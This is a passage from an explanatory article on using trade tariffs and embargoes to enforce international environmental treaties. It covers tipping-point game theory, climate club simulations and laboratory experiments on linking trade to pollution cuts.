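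For a treaty among many states, it helps to express the tipping point as a share of the other states. If r is the ratio of what a state would lose in a total trade war to what it gains by free riding, that share is 1/2 + 1/(2r). When b is 3, a state would lose 12 in a total trade war and gains 3 by free riding, so r is 4 and the share is 62.5 per cent. When b is 1, r is 4/3 and the share is 87.5 per cent. The same percentages would apply to a hundred states with the same ratios. Read loosely as a share of the states that mattered, Montreal's condition of two-thirds of world consumption would have been past the tipping point if r was more than 3. Nobody had measured r when the negotiators chose that figure. Barrett and Dannenberg say research is still needed on whether even the basic condition, r above 1, holds for climate change.

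### Why staying out is the safer choice

However valuable trade is, the share never falls to half. This matters because states have to guess what others will do. Suppose a state has no idea, and treats each of the others as equally likely to join or stay out. In the five-state example, it then expects two others to join, so the two blocs it can choose between are equal in size. Trade gives it no reason to prefer either bloc, so it stays out to free ride. When b is 3, its expected payoff is 12 from joining and 15 from staying out. When b is 1, the payoffs are 8 and 11. The difference in both cases is 3, which is the gain from free riding.

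The state would want to join only if it thought that each of the others was more than 62.5 per cent likely to join when b is 3, or more than 87.5 per cent likely when b is 1. Game theorists call full membership payoff-dominant because it is the stable outcome that everyone likes best, and zero membership risk-dominant because cautious players end up there. Barrett and Dannenberg show that the payoff-dominant and risk-dominant outcomes are never the same with retaliation. They can be the same without it, because the tipping point can lie below half or joining first may carry no risk.

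Retaliation can make a treaty much less likely to succeed. In the cooperation game above, a state that joined alone got 18. If the other four tax it in return, it gets 2, and joining alone changes from a safe choice to the worst one available. Barrett and Dannenberg prove that retaliation always makes cooperation harder. A cooperation game becomes a coordination game or a prisoners' dilemma. A coordination game either becomes a prisoners' dilemma or remains a coordination game with a higher tipping point. A chicken game always becomes a prisoners' dilemma, so the partial treaty it would have supported disappears.

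A failed attempt can also leave states worse off than no attempt. When b is 3, each of the five states gets 17 with free trade and no treaty. If three join, the members get 12 each and the two outsiders get 14 each. If four join, the members get 17 each and the outsider gets 13. No state does better than it would with no treaty until all five join.

When b is 1, there is less to lose. Each state gets 9 with no treaty, and if four join, the members get 11 and the outsider 13. Valuable trade therefore lowers the tipping point but makes states lose more if they don't reach it. This is why Barrett and Dannenberg describe linking the two issues as risky even "at best".

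### What a minimum participation clause adds

All this assumes that each state decides on its own whether to cut pollution and raise tariffs. A treaty with a minimum participation clause changes the order of events. In Barrett and Dannenberg's version there are three steps:

1. Each state decides whether to sign.
2. If enough have signed, the signatories decide together whether to cut pollution and put tariffs on states that don't.
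3. The remaining states each decide whether to cut as well, or to refuse and retaliate.

We solve such a game by starting at the end. Suppose b = 3 and the clause is set at three members. If three states have signed and will certainly carry out the treaty, the other two are past the tipping point. Each gets 17 by cutting and 14 by refusing if the other outsider refuses, or 22 by cutting and 13 by refusing if the other outsider cuts, so both cut. They can avoid the tariffs without becoming members, much as Montreal's Article 4 exempts a non-party that complies. The three signatories can foresee this, so they go ahead, expecting 22 each rather than the 17 they would otherwise have had. If only two had signed, they would call the treaty off and have no obligations.

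A state therefore can't lose by signing. When b is 1 the same reasoning works with the clause set at four.

Signing never hurts a state, but often it makes no difference either, because a state gains from its own signature only if the treaty would otherwise fall short. A state that expects everyone else to stay out has no reason to sign. A state may even prefer to have no treaty if it wrongly assumes that a trade restriction would not change what the others do. If it thinks half of them will cut pollution either way, it expects a payoff of 21 from free riding under free trade and only 12 from joining the treaty. Barrett and Dannenberg, who later had students play the game for money, think that some of the students reasoned in this way.

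The clause also depends on the signatories keeping their commitments, because when membership is at the minimum, each would gain by leaving. When b is 3 and only three states have joined, each gets 12, but any one of them could get 15 by leaving while the other two kept to the treaty. When b is 1 and four have joined, each gets 11 and could get 12 by leaving.

When the treaty has three members, outsiders want to join but members want to leave, because each state compares the tipping point of 2.5 with the number of *other* members. An outsider counts three, which is above the tipping point, while a member counts only two, which is below it. Members want to stay only if there are at least four of them.

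So the treaty has to keep its signatories from leaving until the rest have joined. International law helps to some extent, since a treaty in force binds its parties and most treaties require at least a year's notice of withdrawal. President Donald Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement on climate change, but the agreement's rules did not let it leave before 4 November 2020. A delay like that would give outsiders time to respond to a trade restriction. Barrett and Dannenberg consider it more modest to assume that signatories will stay than to assume, as Nordhaus does, that states will keep a promise not to retaliate. Their treaty has to bind only the states that chose to sign it, while the promise would also have to bind the states that the tariffs were meant to hurt.

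A clause requiring more members before the treaty starts would rely less on good faith. If b is 3 and the treaty needs four members to start, each of the four has three partners and gets 17 by staying, against 14 by leaving, so none wants to leave. But if b is 1, the equivalent clause would require all five states, and a single reluctant government could keep the treaty from starting.

### Why states would agree to the clause

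It is less obvious why states that intend to free ride would accept a minimum participation clause. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2003) examines this with a different three-stage game, which has no trade restriction. The states first choose the minimum number of members, then decide whether to sign, and then settle how much each will do. In this game, the states choose a minimum that sustains a partial treaty, and often all agree to it even when some do not intend to sign.

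The pollution game on its own shows how that can happen. Without a minimum-participation clause, the five-state treaty stops at three members, and the two outsiders get 11 each. Suppose the states set the minimum at four. Each of the four signatories then gets 8 if it signs and 5 if it refuses, because the treaty fails without its signature, so it signs. Even a state that is sure it will be the outsider should vote for the higher minimum, since it gets 13 by free riding on four members and only 11 by free riding on three.

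By the same logic, the states could set the minimum at five and get 10 each. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), a separate paper with a similar title, shows that players will vote to require an efficient coalition size and that this coalition will then form. In the five-state example, the efficient coalition is all five states.

Barrett's point about renegotiation suggests why a minimum participation clause may not be enough without trade restrictions. Suppose the minimum is five and one state refuses to sign. If the other four give up, they get 5 each. If they rewrite the clause and go ahead without the fifth, they get 8 each, so they have good reason to go ahead. The state that refused then gets 13, instead of the 10 it would have got by signing. If it foresaw this, it had good reason to refuse.

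The trade restriction removes that reason to refuse. If trade is worth 3 per partner and the other four states go ahead with a restriction in place, the fifth state loses 12 in trade by refusing, which leaves it 9 worse off instead of 3 better off.

### Adding leakage

Barrett and Dannenberg left leakage out of their model, though they expected it to make a small group of states less willing to cut pollution alone and more willing to restrict trade. Barrett had included leakage in a 2016 article. Ruhr University Bochum's lecture slides, *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), set out that article formula by formula.

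His broader argument in that article is that states are bad at enforcing agreements but fairly good at coordinating, so treaties should give them something to coordinate on. Eradicating smallpox was naturally a coordination problem. In his simplified version, a state that eliminated the disease at home was worse off than one that didn't, unless all the others eliminated it too. Once they had, the disease was gone everywhere and no state needed the costly and risky vaccine. Cutting CFCs had no natural tipping point, so the Montreal negotiators had to create one by banning trade with non-parties.

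To compare the 2016 model with the other one, let L be the share of the members' cuts that leaks away to outsiders, and g the value of trade with one partner. If trade stays free and k other states cut, a state gets:

- β(k + 1)(1 − L) by cutting
- βk(1 − L) + α by refusing

Leakage makes free riding more attractive. The leakage rate can vary with membership, but a constant rate is enough to show this. If β = 2, α = 5 and a quarter of each cut leaks away, a state gains only 1.5 from its own cut, and its payoff is 3.5 higher if it refuses to cut than if it cuts. Without leakage, the difference is 3.

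If the members ban trade with outsiders, nothing can leak, but states on both sides lose the trade between them:

- β(k + 1) − g(N − k − 1) by cutting
- βk + α − gk by refusing

If every partner is worth the same, setting these equal gives a tipping point of (N − 1)/2 + (α − β)/(2g), which is Barrett and Dannenberg's formula with g in place of b − c. The leakage rate doesn't appear because the ban has stopped the leakage. The two models thus reach the same tipping point from rather different starting points, and it is always above half.

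Leakage does change how willing the members are to carry out the ban, as Barrett argued of Montreal. Suppose that g is 1, that a quarter of the members' cuts would leak under free trade, and that four of the five states have joined. Without a ban, each member loses 2 of the 8 it would otherwise get from the four cuts. With a ban, it gets those 2 back and loses trade worth 1 with the single outsider, so it is better off. If g were 3, each member would lose more from the ban than it got back.

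### States that differ

The analysis so far treats states as identical, and Barrett and Dannenberg acknowledge that dropping this assumption would change both the gains and the tipping point. In *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, Eichner and Pethig (2015) modelled two groups of countries that differ in how much fuel they want and how much environmental damage they suffer, and asked whether the threat of an embargo would bring every country into a treaty. For some parameter values, the threat stabilised a global agreement that would otherwise have collapsed. For others, the embargo was unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive.

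That result is less encouraging than the one for identical states, but other work still supports the idea of a tipping point. *Boon or Bane?* (2018) suggests that the threat of trade sanctions might complete a climate treaty only after a large enough coalition has formed.

When states differ, the number of members is also a poor measure of how close a treaty is to tipping. The (N − 1)/2 in the formula represents half of a state's trade, and it equals half of the other states only because every partner accounts for the same share of that trade. A small country that sends nearly all its exports to two large states may want to join as soon as those two have, while a country that trades mostly with non-members may stay out even after a hundred states have joined.

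## Economic models of whether the threat is credible and large enough

Once a state has stayed out, the parties have to decide whether to carry out their threat. The threat has already failed to bring that state in, and restricting the trade may hurt the parties too. If the restrictions would leave them worse off, the threat is not credible, and a state that realizes this will ignore it.

### When restricting trade pays for itself

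A trade restriction can benefit the parties by stopping leakage. In the earlier example, four of the five states are in the treaty, and a quarter of the benefit of their cuts leaks away. Banning trade with the outsider saves each party 2, so the parties gain from the ban if that trade is worth less than 2 to each of them. If it is worth more, they lose by imposing the ban, and their threat is not credible.

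The trade lost to the ban must also outweigh the outsider's gain from free riding, which in this example happens when trade with each partner is worth more than 0.75. The threat is therefore both credible and large enough when that value is between 0.75 and 2.

That range shrinks with less leakage. If a tenth of the benefit leaked, each member would lose only 0.8, and the range would run from 0.75 to 0.8. If less than about 9 per cent leaked, no value of trade would work.

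The threat to ban trade can also lack credibility when few states have joined the treaty and become credible as more join. Suppose there are five states, trade with each partner is worth 1, and a quarter of the treaty's benefit leaks. Three members would each recover 1.5 by banning trade with the two outsiders but lose 2, so they would not do it. Four members would each recover 2 and lose 1, so they would.

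A tariff can benefit the country that imposes it even without leakage. Achim Hagen and Jan Schneider explain how in *Boon or Bane?*. When a large importer taxes a foreign good, it buys less of the good, and foreign sellers lower their price. The importer then pays less for its imports relative to what it earns from its exports, which economists call an improvement in its terms of trade. But the tariff also prevents some worthwhile trade. In a simple model, the gain grows in proportion to the tariff and the loss grows with its square.

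Suppose a 1 per cent tariff brings the importer $6 billion and costs it $1 billion. A 3 per cent tariff then brings in $18 billion and costs $9 billion, which is the best the importer can do. At 6 per cent the gain and the cost are both $36 billion, and above that the importer is worse off than with no tariff. The world loses at any tariff rate, because the importer gets its better price at the exporter's expense. But a moderate tariff can hurt an outsider while benefiting the members, at least until the outsider responds with its own tariffs.

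### Barrett's case against blunt threats

In the example with leakage, raising the value of trade from 1 to 3 triples the size of the threat but makes it no longer credible. More generally, Barrett argued in 2008 that punishments usually become less credible as they become more severe.

He illustrated the credibility problem with a penalty in the Kyoto Protocol, under which the parties could bar a country that broke its emission limit from trading emission permits. Suspending a large seller would raise the price of permits and hurt buyers, while suspending a large buyer would lower the price and hurt sellers. Either way, the penalty would hurt some of the countries that had kept their promises, and they might refuse to impose it.

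Barrett also worried about legitimacy. When Britain brought climate change to the United Nations Security Council, many countries without a seat were angry because they thought the issue belonged in the General Assembly, where every country has a vote. Barrett expected harsh trade restrictions in support of an unfair climate treaty to cause similar resentment and perhaps a trade war. Legitimacy therefore affects credibility, because members that expect retaliation have more to lose by carrying out the threat. They may also write weaker obligations into the treaty so that nobody has to impose the penalty.

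Barrett proposed separate treaties for industries such as aluminium, steel and cement. Production in these industries moves easily between countries, so restricting trade with outsiders would prevent a lot of leakage. Members would also not want outsiders to have an unfair advantage. Poor countries would get money to help them comply, which would make the restriction fairer. Aluminium looked especially promising because twelve countries made 82 per cent of the world's supply.

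Restricting trade in one industry's goods is a smaller threat than restricting all trade, but it also has a smaller cost to outweigh, because a state that joins has to clean up only that industry. The approach does not work for industries whose products are seldom traded. Countries rarely trade electricity with one another, for example, so a treaty like one for aluminium would give them little power over a neighbour's coal plants.

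### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, proposed a club of countries that would put the same low percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Each member would charge at least an agreed price for emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide, through a tax or a permit system.

Nordhaus simulated this club with 15 countries and regions, using 2011 figures for output, emissions and trade. He ran 44 versions, combining carbon prices of $12.50, $25, $50 and $100 a tonne with tariffs from 0 to 10 per cent. In each version, the carbon price equalled the assumed global damage from a tonne of emissions.

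One of his examples shows how the tariff affects a single country's choice. The carbon price is $25, the other rich countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to join.

| Effect on the United States, $ billion a year | Joins | Stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting its emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Climate damage avoided | 10.7 | 7.3 |
| **Total with no tariffs** | **−1.2** | **7.0** |
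| Effect of a 4 per cent tariff | 36.7 | −15.6 |
| **Total with the tariff** | **35.5** | **−8.6** |

Without the tariff, the United States is $8.2 billion better off staying out, but with it, the country is $44.1 billion better off joining. Most of the change comes from the $36.7 billion that it gains as a member by taxing the countries still outside. The tariffs it avoids by joining would have cost it only $15.6 billion. The example therefore depends heavily on outsiders accepting the tariffs without responding.

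Without a tariff, no region joined in any version. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, tariffs of 2 or 3 per cent were enough to bring in nearly every region. At $50, a 6 per cent tariff left two regions outside. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring in every region.

A high carbon price is much harder to enforce than a low one because the cost of joining rises faster than the price. With every region in the club, a price of $25 cuts emissions by 18 per cent and a price of $100 cuts them by 72 per cent. Members make four times the cuts, and the last tonne costs four times as much to avoid, so the total cost is about sixteen times as high. But a given tariff harms an outsider equally at either price. With moderate tariffs, the $100 club attracted so few members that the global average carbon price was lower than with the $50 club.

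Canada joined in 88 per cent of the model versions with a tariff and the European Union in 83 per cent, but India joined in only 53 per cent and South Africa in 45 per cent. South Africa's economy emits a lot of carbon relative to its output, so it has to choose between expensive cuts and expensive tariffs.

Nordhaus's tariffs are credible because members profit from imposing them. But his simulation assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, and he proposed changing trade law to forbid retaliation. Barrett and Dannenberg do not believe that states would keep a promise not to retaliate (see the theory section).

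A tariff threat works only if members will exempt a state that joins, and members that profit from the tariff may be reluctant to do so. Nordhaus's club rules require free entry to members' markets, but each new member has to trust the others to follow those rules.

### What happens when outsiders retaliate

Hagen and Schneider tested the club again with retaliation. They used the same number of regions, the same four estimates of climate damage and tariffs from 1 to 10 per cent, but a fuller model of production and trade. Club members set a carbon price equal to the damage a tonne of emissions does to all of them together, so the price rises as the club grows. Hagen and Schneider checked all 32,767 possible clubs to see whether any member would want to leave or any outsider to join.

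The table gives the lowest tariff they tested at which a club of all 15 regions holds together.

| Worldwide damage per tonne of carbon dioxide | Outsiders do not retaliate | Outsiders retaliate with the same tariff |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 1% | 1% |
| $25 | 2% | 3% |
| $50 | 5% | 6% |
| $100 | 10% | Not even at 10% |

Retaliation makes little difference to a complete club, because a region that left would face a trade war with fourteen others, but it matters far more when a club is starting. With climate damage of $25 a tonne and a 2 per cent tariff, Nordhaus estimated that the United States would gain $23 billion a year as the club's only member. Hagen and Schneider found that with retaliation it would lose about $10 billion, and that China would lose about $30 billion in the same position. No region would then want to be the first member, so having no club is also a stable outcome.

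To overcome this, a club needs well over half of the world's economic output. In the 2011 data, Europe had 26 per cent, the United States 22 per cent, China 11 per cent and Japan 8 per cent. Europe and the United States together would fall short with 48 per cent, as would all the other regions combined with 52 per cent. China's share has grown since then, which makes it harder for a club to reach the required size without China.

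Tariffs can break up an existing club. In this model, some regions cooperate without any trade penalty. When damage is $12.50 a tonne, a club with 58 per cent of world output is stable, but it cuts world emissions by only about 1 per cent. When damage is $50 or $100 a tonne, the stable club has 32 per cent of world output. In most versions of the model, if the stable club starts imposing tariffs and outsiders retaliate, all its members eventually leave. Tariffs help the club grow only when damage is $12.50, or when damage is $25 and the tariff is above 7 per cent. A small club might therefore do better to recruit members by other means first and introduce the tariff later.

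A small club can sometimes survive retaliation. Hagen and Schneider report that Christoph Böhringer, Jared Carbone and Thomas Rutherford, in *The Strategic Value of Carbon Tariffs* (2016), modeled a coalition taxing the carbon in outsiders' exports, in which each outsider could join, retaliate or do nothing. The tariffs still improved the prospects for cooperation. But the three economists did not check whether the coalition's members would want to stay, and Hagen and Schneider found that members' willingness to stay was the problem.

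The credibility of a trade threat also depends on the size of the target country. In 2017, Böhringer and Rutherford simulated the use of tariffs to push the United States back into the Paris Agreement. According to Hagen and Schneider, the simulations showed that even a trade war was not a credible threat, because the United States has too much power in world markets. Trade threats may therefore be least credible against the countries whose membership matters most.

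### Embargoes on the last outsider

Eichner and Pethig studied a much harsher penalty, a complete ban on trade with the outsider, and checked directly whether the members would want to carry it out. Their model has two groups of five countries. Nine of the ten have joined a climate treaty and the tenth is deciding whether to join. The embargo can have four effects, depending on whether the full treaty would be stable with and without it.

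| | Treaty holds under free trade | Treaty fails under free trade |
|---|---|---|
| **Treaty holds with an embargo** | Embargo is unnecessary | Embargo is effective |
| **Treaty fails with an embargo** | Embargo is counterproductive | Embargo is ineffective |

When the groups differed only in how much climate change harmed them, the embargo never helped. In some cases with low damage, it destroyed a treaty that would otherwise have held. This happened because countries with the same resources and tastes have nothing to trade with one another. Banning trade with the outsider therefore ended all of the members' foreign trade, and the full treaty was unstable without any trade.

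The embargo had more force when countries differed in their fuel demand, because members then had reasons to trade with each other and an outsider missed out on that trade. In one set of simulations, the parameter for fuel demand was fixed at 100 for the first group of countries and varied above and below that for the second. The embargo was ineffective when the second group's parameter was up to 19 higher, effective when it was about 19 to 48 higher, and unnecessary beyond that.

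But in every case where the embargo would have worked, at least one group of members did better by continuing to trade with the outsider, so Eichner and Pethig concluded that the threat was not credible. Payments from the members that gained to those that lost could make it credible only in a small range of cases, where fuel was neither very cheap nor very expensive to extract.

This test of credibility is strict because it requires that no member be worse off. Real treaty members might accept a small loss to preserve a treaty. The modelled countries are imaginary, so the results cannot be used to estimate how often a real embargo would fail. They do show that a threat can be severe enough to bring in the last outsider and still not be credible, and that the members' trade with one another helps make the threat work.

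### Starting with a committed core

*Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025) has the most encouraging results among models that allow retaliation. Its model covers 13 countries, the European Union and five groups of other countries, with 18 industries and data mostly from 2014. A core of members moves first, and the other countries then decide whether to join. Members and outsiders can each set the tariffs on the other that serve them best, instead of a fixed rate of up to 10 per cent.

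Farrokhi and Lashkaripour calculated the highest carbon price at which every country would still join. With the European Union and the United States as the core, that price was $53 a tonne, and world emissions fell by 18.6 per cent. Adding China to the core raised the price to $89 and the cut to 28 per cent, which was 68 per cent of what an ideal worldwide carbon tax would achieve. With the European Union alone as the core, the cut was 33 per cent of that ideal.

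They also tested border taxes on the carbon in imports, without any club. These taxes reduced world emissions by only another 1.3 per cent, far less than the threat of losing trade did. Such taxes depend on an industry's average emissions, so a single foreign firm gains nothing by becoming cleaner. They also don't cover goods that never cross a border, and they lower the world price of fuel, which encourages countries without a carbon tax to burn more of it.

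The committed core helps explain why retaliation does not ruin this club. No country has to join alone, and one that trades heavily with the core may want to join whatever others do. Each new member adds to the pressure on countries still outside. But the simulation starts with the core already in place. In Hagen and Schneider's model, where any member can leave, the main difficulty is assembling a large enough core.

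Countries may also need money to stay in an agreement. Farrokhi, Lashkaripour and Taheri (2025), in *A Framework for Integrating Climate Goals into Trade Agreements*, found that the countries that gain most from trade agreements also produce more trade-related emissions. This makes market access a promising source of pressure, because the states that most need to cut emissions have the most to lose. But a carbon tax in one country raises costs for consumers in others. *Climate clubs and carbon border adjustments*, an overview of this research, describes redistribution as necessary to keep countries in when carbon pricing would erode their gains from trade. These payments serve much the same purpose as the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund.

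### Why the models disagree

The four main simulations differ in how harsh the penalty is, whether outsiders can respond, and how the club gets started.

| Model | Penalty | Retaliation | How the club starts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | Tariff of up to 10% | None | Any group of countries can join or leave together | Small tariffs bring in nearly everyone if the carbon price is modest |
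| Hagen and Schneider | Tariff of up to 10% | At the same rate | Regions join or leave one at a time | A large club grows and a small one collapses |
| Eichner and Pethig | Complete embargo | Trade has already stopped | All but one country are in | Where the embargo would work, members would not impose it without side payments |
| Farrokhi and Lashkaripour | The tariff that serves members best | The tariff that serves outsiders best | A core moves first | Everyone joins, at a carbon price that depends on the core |

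Whether countries act together or alone matters as much as retaliation. Nordhaus counted a club as stable only if no group of countries could do better by joining or leaving together. Suppose nobody has joined, and ten countries would all gain by joining at once, but any country that joined alone would lose. By Nordhaus's test, the empty club is unstable, because those ten would join together. Hagen and Schneider asked only whether one region would join or leave by itself, so by their test the empty club is stable. Real governments fall in between, since they can talk and sign a treaty together but cannot be sure that the others will ratify it. A minimum participation clause brings them closer to Nordhaus's assumption that countries can act together.

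The choice between a tariff and an embargo also explains much of the disagreement about credibility. A small tariff can earn money for the members, so they need little persuading to impose it. An embargo earns no money on the trade it stops, so it can benefit them only in other ways, such as by reducing leakage or getting them better prices on the remaining trade.

### What simulations cannot settle

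These models calculate what a government would do if it knew the costs and cared only about its country's overall welfare. Nordhaus deliberately left out ideology, party politics and short-sightedness. Real governments also listen to particular industries. A steel industry that wants protection might get its government to carry out a threat that costs the country money, while exporters afraid of retaliation might block one that would benefit it.

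The models also rely on uncertain figures. When Nordhaus varied the cost of cutting emissions by a factor of three, the results changed considerably at carbon prices of $50 and $100. His model covers a single period, so it could not show whether a club would survive as its carbon price rose. It also leaves out the value of a reputation for carrying out threats, which might lead members to punish an outsider even at a loss.

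Nobody can check the predictions against a real climate club with trade penalties, because no past climate treaty has been one. Nordhaus ran his model starting with the Kyoto Protocol's industrial members and no tariffs, and every run ended with no cooperation. That fits Kyoto's failure, but most models of free riding without penalties would predict the same result. As Harstad points out, Kyoto and Paris are the only two global climate agreements to learn from, so economists have to rely on simplified models.

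When a model has two stable outcomes, it cannot predict which one governments would reach. In Hagen and Schneider's simulations, a full club and no club can both be stable with the same tariffs, costs and climate damage. The outcome depends on what each government expects the others to do, and trade data do not measure those expectations.

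## Laboratory experiments on linking trade to cooperation

Barrett and Dannenberg paid 600 undergraduates at two German universities to play a game with the payoffs from their five-state model, to see which of its two stable outcomes the players would reach. The students could choose to link trade to pollution cuts, so that those who cut would trade freely only with others who cut.

### How the game worked

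The students sat at computers in anonymous groups of five and could not talk. In each round, every student handed in a red or a black card. Red stood for cutting pollution and black for free riding, though neither trade nor public goods appeared in the instructions.

A group could play with or without the link. In the unlinked game, everybody received the full value of free trade whichever card they handed in, so a black card always earned 3 tokens more than a red one. In the linked game, two students traded freely only if they had handed in cards of the same colour.

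Half of the groups played with what Barrett and Dannenberg called High payoffs, where free trade with each partner was worth 3 tokens. In these groups, red was the better choice in the linked game if at least three of the other four students played it. The rest had Low payoffs, where free trade was worth 1 token per partner and red was the better choice only if all four others played it.

Every group first played five rounds of the unlinked game. The students then voted on whether to link, saw how each member had voted, and played the chosen game for five rounds. They did this four times, for a total of 25 rounds.

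The groups voted under one of three rules. Under the Unilateral rule, a single vote for linking moved the whole group into the linked game, where everyone could play either colour. Under the Multilateral rule, linking needed three votes out of five with High payoffs and four with Low. If it passed, the students who voted for it had to play red for all five rounds, while the others could still choose. This rule works like a binding treaty with a minimum participation clause.

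The Majority rule required the same number of votes but committed nobody to playing red. Barrett and Dannenberg compare it to a decision by the parties to the United Nations climate convention, which can pass by a three-quarters vote but is not legally binding.

### Acting alone is faster but riskier

Twenty groups played under each combination of voting rule and payoffs. The last column of the table shows the average earnings of all 20 groups, linked or not, over the four phases that followed a vote. For comparison, each player would earn 17 tokens per round with High payoffs and 9 with Low if nobody ever cooperated, and 22 and 14 if everyone always did.

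| Rule and payoffs | Groups linking after first vote | Groups linking after last vote | Red cards in linked groups | Average tokens per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral, High | 16 | 16 | 85–94% | 20.3 |
| Majority, High | 7 | 17 | 97–99% | 20.4 |
| Multilateral, High | 10 | 19 | 98–100% | 21.0 |
| Unilateral, Low | 20 | 15 | 58–72% | 11.4 |
| Majority, Low | 5 | 8 | 84–90% | 11.4 |
| Multilateral, Low | 8 | 15 | 97–100% | 12.4 |

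With High payoffs and the Unilateral rule, 19 of the 20 groups tried linking at some point. Fifteen of them coordinated on red and four failed. With Low payoffs, all 20 groups tried it and fewer than half succeeded.

Linking could raise cooperation without raising average earnings. After the first vote under the Unilateral rule with High payoffs, students in linked groups played red 85 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent in unlinked groups. Both kinds of group earned an average of 18.9 tokens. The linked groups lost trade whenever their members played different colours.

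With Low payoffs, the 20 groups averaged 11.3 tokens in the opening rounds without the link and slightly less, 10.8, after first adopting it. Earnings might have fallen without the link too, because cooperation in an unlinked game usually fades. The few groups that later went back to the unlinked game earned only about 10.

Groups rarely recovered after coordination failed. Barrett and Dannenberg counted 18 such failures under the Unilateral rule. In 15 of them, the group either linked again and failed again or gave up on linking. A student who has played red and lost trade with half the group has little reason to expect a better result next time.

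Groups under the Multilateral rule took longer to start linking. Only 10 groups with High payoffs and eight with Low payoffs linked after the first vote, but 19 and 15 did so after the last. A vote that fell short only delayed these groups, so they could try again without having had a bad experience.

Once a group had linked under this rule, nearly every card was red. This was partly because the rules required three or four members to play red. But the students who could still choose, up to two with High payoffs and one with Low payoffs, almost always played red as well. This supports the tipping model's central prediction that outsiders will want to join once enough other members are firmly committed.

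The Multilateral rule's advantage was clearest with Low payoffs, where Multilateral groups earned more than Unilateral groups after every vote. With High payoffs, the difference in average earnings was too small to be statistically significant, because most Unilateral groups succeeded and they started sooner. With either set of payoffs, the Multilateral rule protected against bad results, since its lowest-earning quarter of groups earned more than the lowest-earning quarter under the Unilateral rule.

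So the case for waiting until enough states have committed is strongest when the value of the trade at stake barely outweighs the gains from free riding. When trade is worth much more, a few states that go ahead on their own have a reasonable chance of bringing in the rest.

### A vote that binds nobody

Results under the Majority rule help show whether the vote or the commitment made the difference. Majority groups did no better than Unilateral groups after any of the four votes. Students in Majority groups were more likely to play red once their group had linked, but fewer of these groups linked in the early phases, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. With Low payoffs, only eight Majority groups were linking at the end, compared with 15 Multilateral groups.

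The payoffs may explain why commitment mattered more in the Low groups. In those groups, playing red was worthwhile only if everybody did it. If four students had voted to link, each had to trust the one who had voted against it and believe that the other supporters did too. With High payoffs, a group could tolerate one free rider. Majority groups with High payoffs played red at least 97 per cent of the time when they linked, even though nobody was required to.

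In *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements*, the journal version of this study, Barrett and Dannenberg (2022) again found the multilateral approach superior. They concluded that it needs a majority both to agree and to commit. In their view, a treaty helps mainly by assuring states of what its parties will do, and letting states announce what they would like to do is not enough. If the same is true of governments, a joint declaration in favour of restricting trade would be a poor substitute for a ratified treaty.

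### Why groups put off linking

Under the Multilateral rule, voting to link could not lower a student's earnings if the others responded as the model predicts. Yet across the High and Low payoffs combined, most groups under this rule stayed with the unlinked game after the first vote.

One reason was that the unlinked game had started well for some of them. With High payoffs, each additional group member who cooperated by playing red in the first round made a student about 14 percentage points more likely to vote against linking.

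Expectations about the linked game may also have affected how the students voted. After the experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg asked them how they had expected the others to play. Multilateral players who had never played the linked game expected much the same behaviour in both games, while those who had played it expected a difference. The second group may have learned this by playing, so the answers don't prove that expectations caused the votes.

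*Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good* (Barrett and Dannenberg 2015; journal version 2017) reports an earlier experiment that examined this reluctance more closely, with 300 students at the University of Magdeburg. Groups of five voted by simple majority on whether to play an ordinary prisoners' dilemma or a game with a tipping point. The vote did not commit anyone to playing red.

This experiment did not involve trade. In the tipping game, a student who played black always got 5 tokens and gained nothing from other students' red cards. A treaty can have a similar effect by setting a technical standard that becomes more useful as more countries adopt it. In one version of the experiment, each student earned 10 tokens under full cooperation in either game. In the other, each red card in the tipping game cost an extra 2 tokens, so full cooperation earned each student only 8.

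When both games could pay 10, eleven of the 20 groups chose the tipping game at once, the other nine switched to it at the next vote, and all 20 stayed with it. When the tipping game could pay only 8, all 20 groups started with the prisoners' dilemma and ten never left it. Four of the ten that switched waited until the last vote.

In the version with the extra cost, students playing the prisoners' dilemma handed in red cards 62 per cent of the time in the first round and 5 per cent by the twentieth. Every group that tried the tipping game reached full cooperation. The groups that stayed in the prisoners' dilemma were hoping for 10 tokens that they almost never got. The groups that cooperated best in the prisoners' dilemma were the least likely to leave it, so their early success probably cost them money.

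The groups that switched may have had more cooperative members, who might have done well in any game. To test this, Barrett and Dannenberg looked at students who had opposed the switch but were in the minority. Three-quarters of them earned more in the tipping game than they had before it. The evidence is statistically weak, but it suggests that the game itself helped.

A voluntary agreement that works moderately well could therefore delay a stricter one that would work better. The Magdeburg students' choices also suggest that a fairly small extra cost, in this case 2 tokens, can deter groups that would gain from paying it. Trade restrictions cost something to run even when every state has joined, because customs officers still have to check shipments. The linkage experiment did not include this cost, so full cooperation paid the same with or without the link.

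### From students to governments

The stakes in the linkage experiment were small. Under High payoffs, at 25 tokens to the euro, a student would have left with €17 if their group never cooperated and €22 if it always did. A student who took a chance on a red card risked a few cents and was accountable to no one, whereas a government that takes the equivalent risk may lose an export industry and then an election. Governments might therefore hesitate longer than the students did, although, unlike the students, they can negotiate in private before they commit.

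All five players were identical, so it made no difference which three or four of them joined, whereas a real treaty's prospects depend on which states join first.

Barrett and Dannenberg also assumed cooperation on trade in the unlinked game, so they avoided describing failures in the linked game as trade wars. A group of students that failed with the link could vote to remove it and regain free trade in the next round. States that have imposed tariffs on one another may find them much harder to remove, since protected industries will lobby to keep them. The damage from a failed attempt could therefore last longer than it did in the laboratory.

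Once a group in the experiment had linked trade to cooperation, the computer automatically applied the loss of trade to both sides. The students never had to decide whether to give up their own trade to punish a free rider, which is the step where the threat of an embargo failed in Eichner and Pethig's simulations. The experiment therefore tests whether people will coordinate when they know the penalty is certain. Other evidence is needed to judge whether the penalty is credible.

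### Bluefin tuna and a ban that hits everybody

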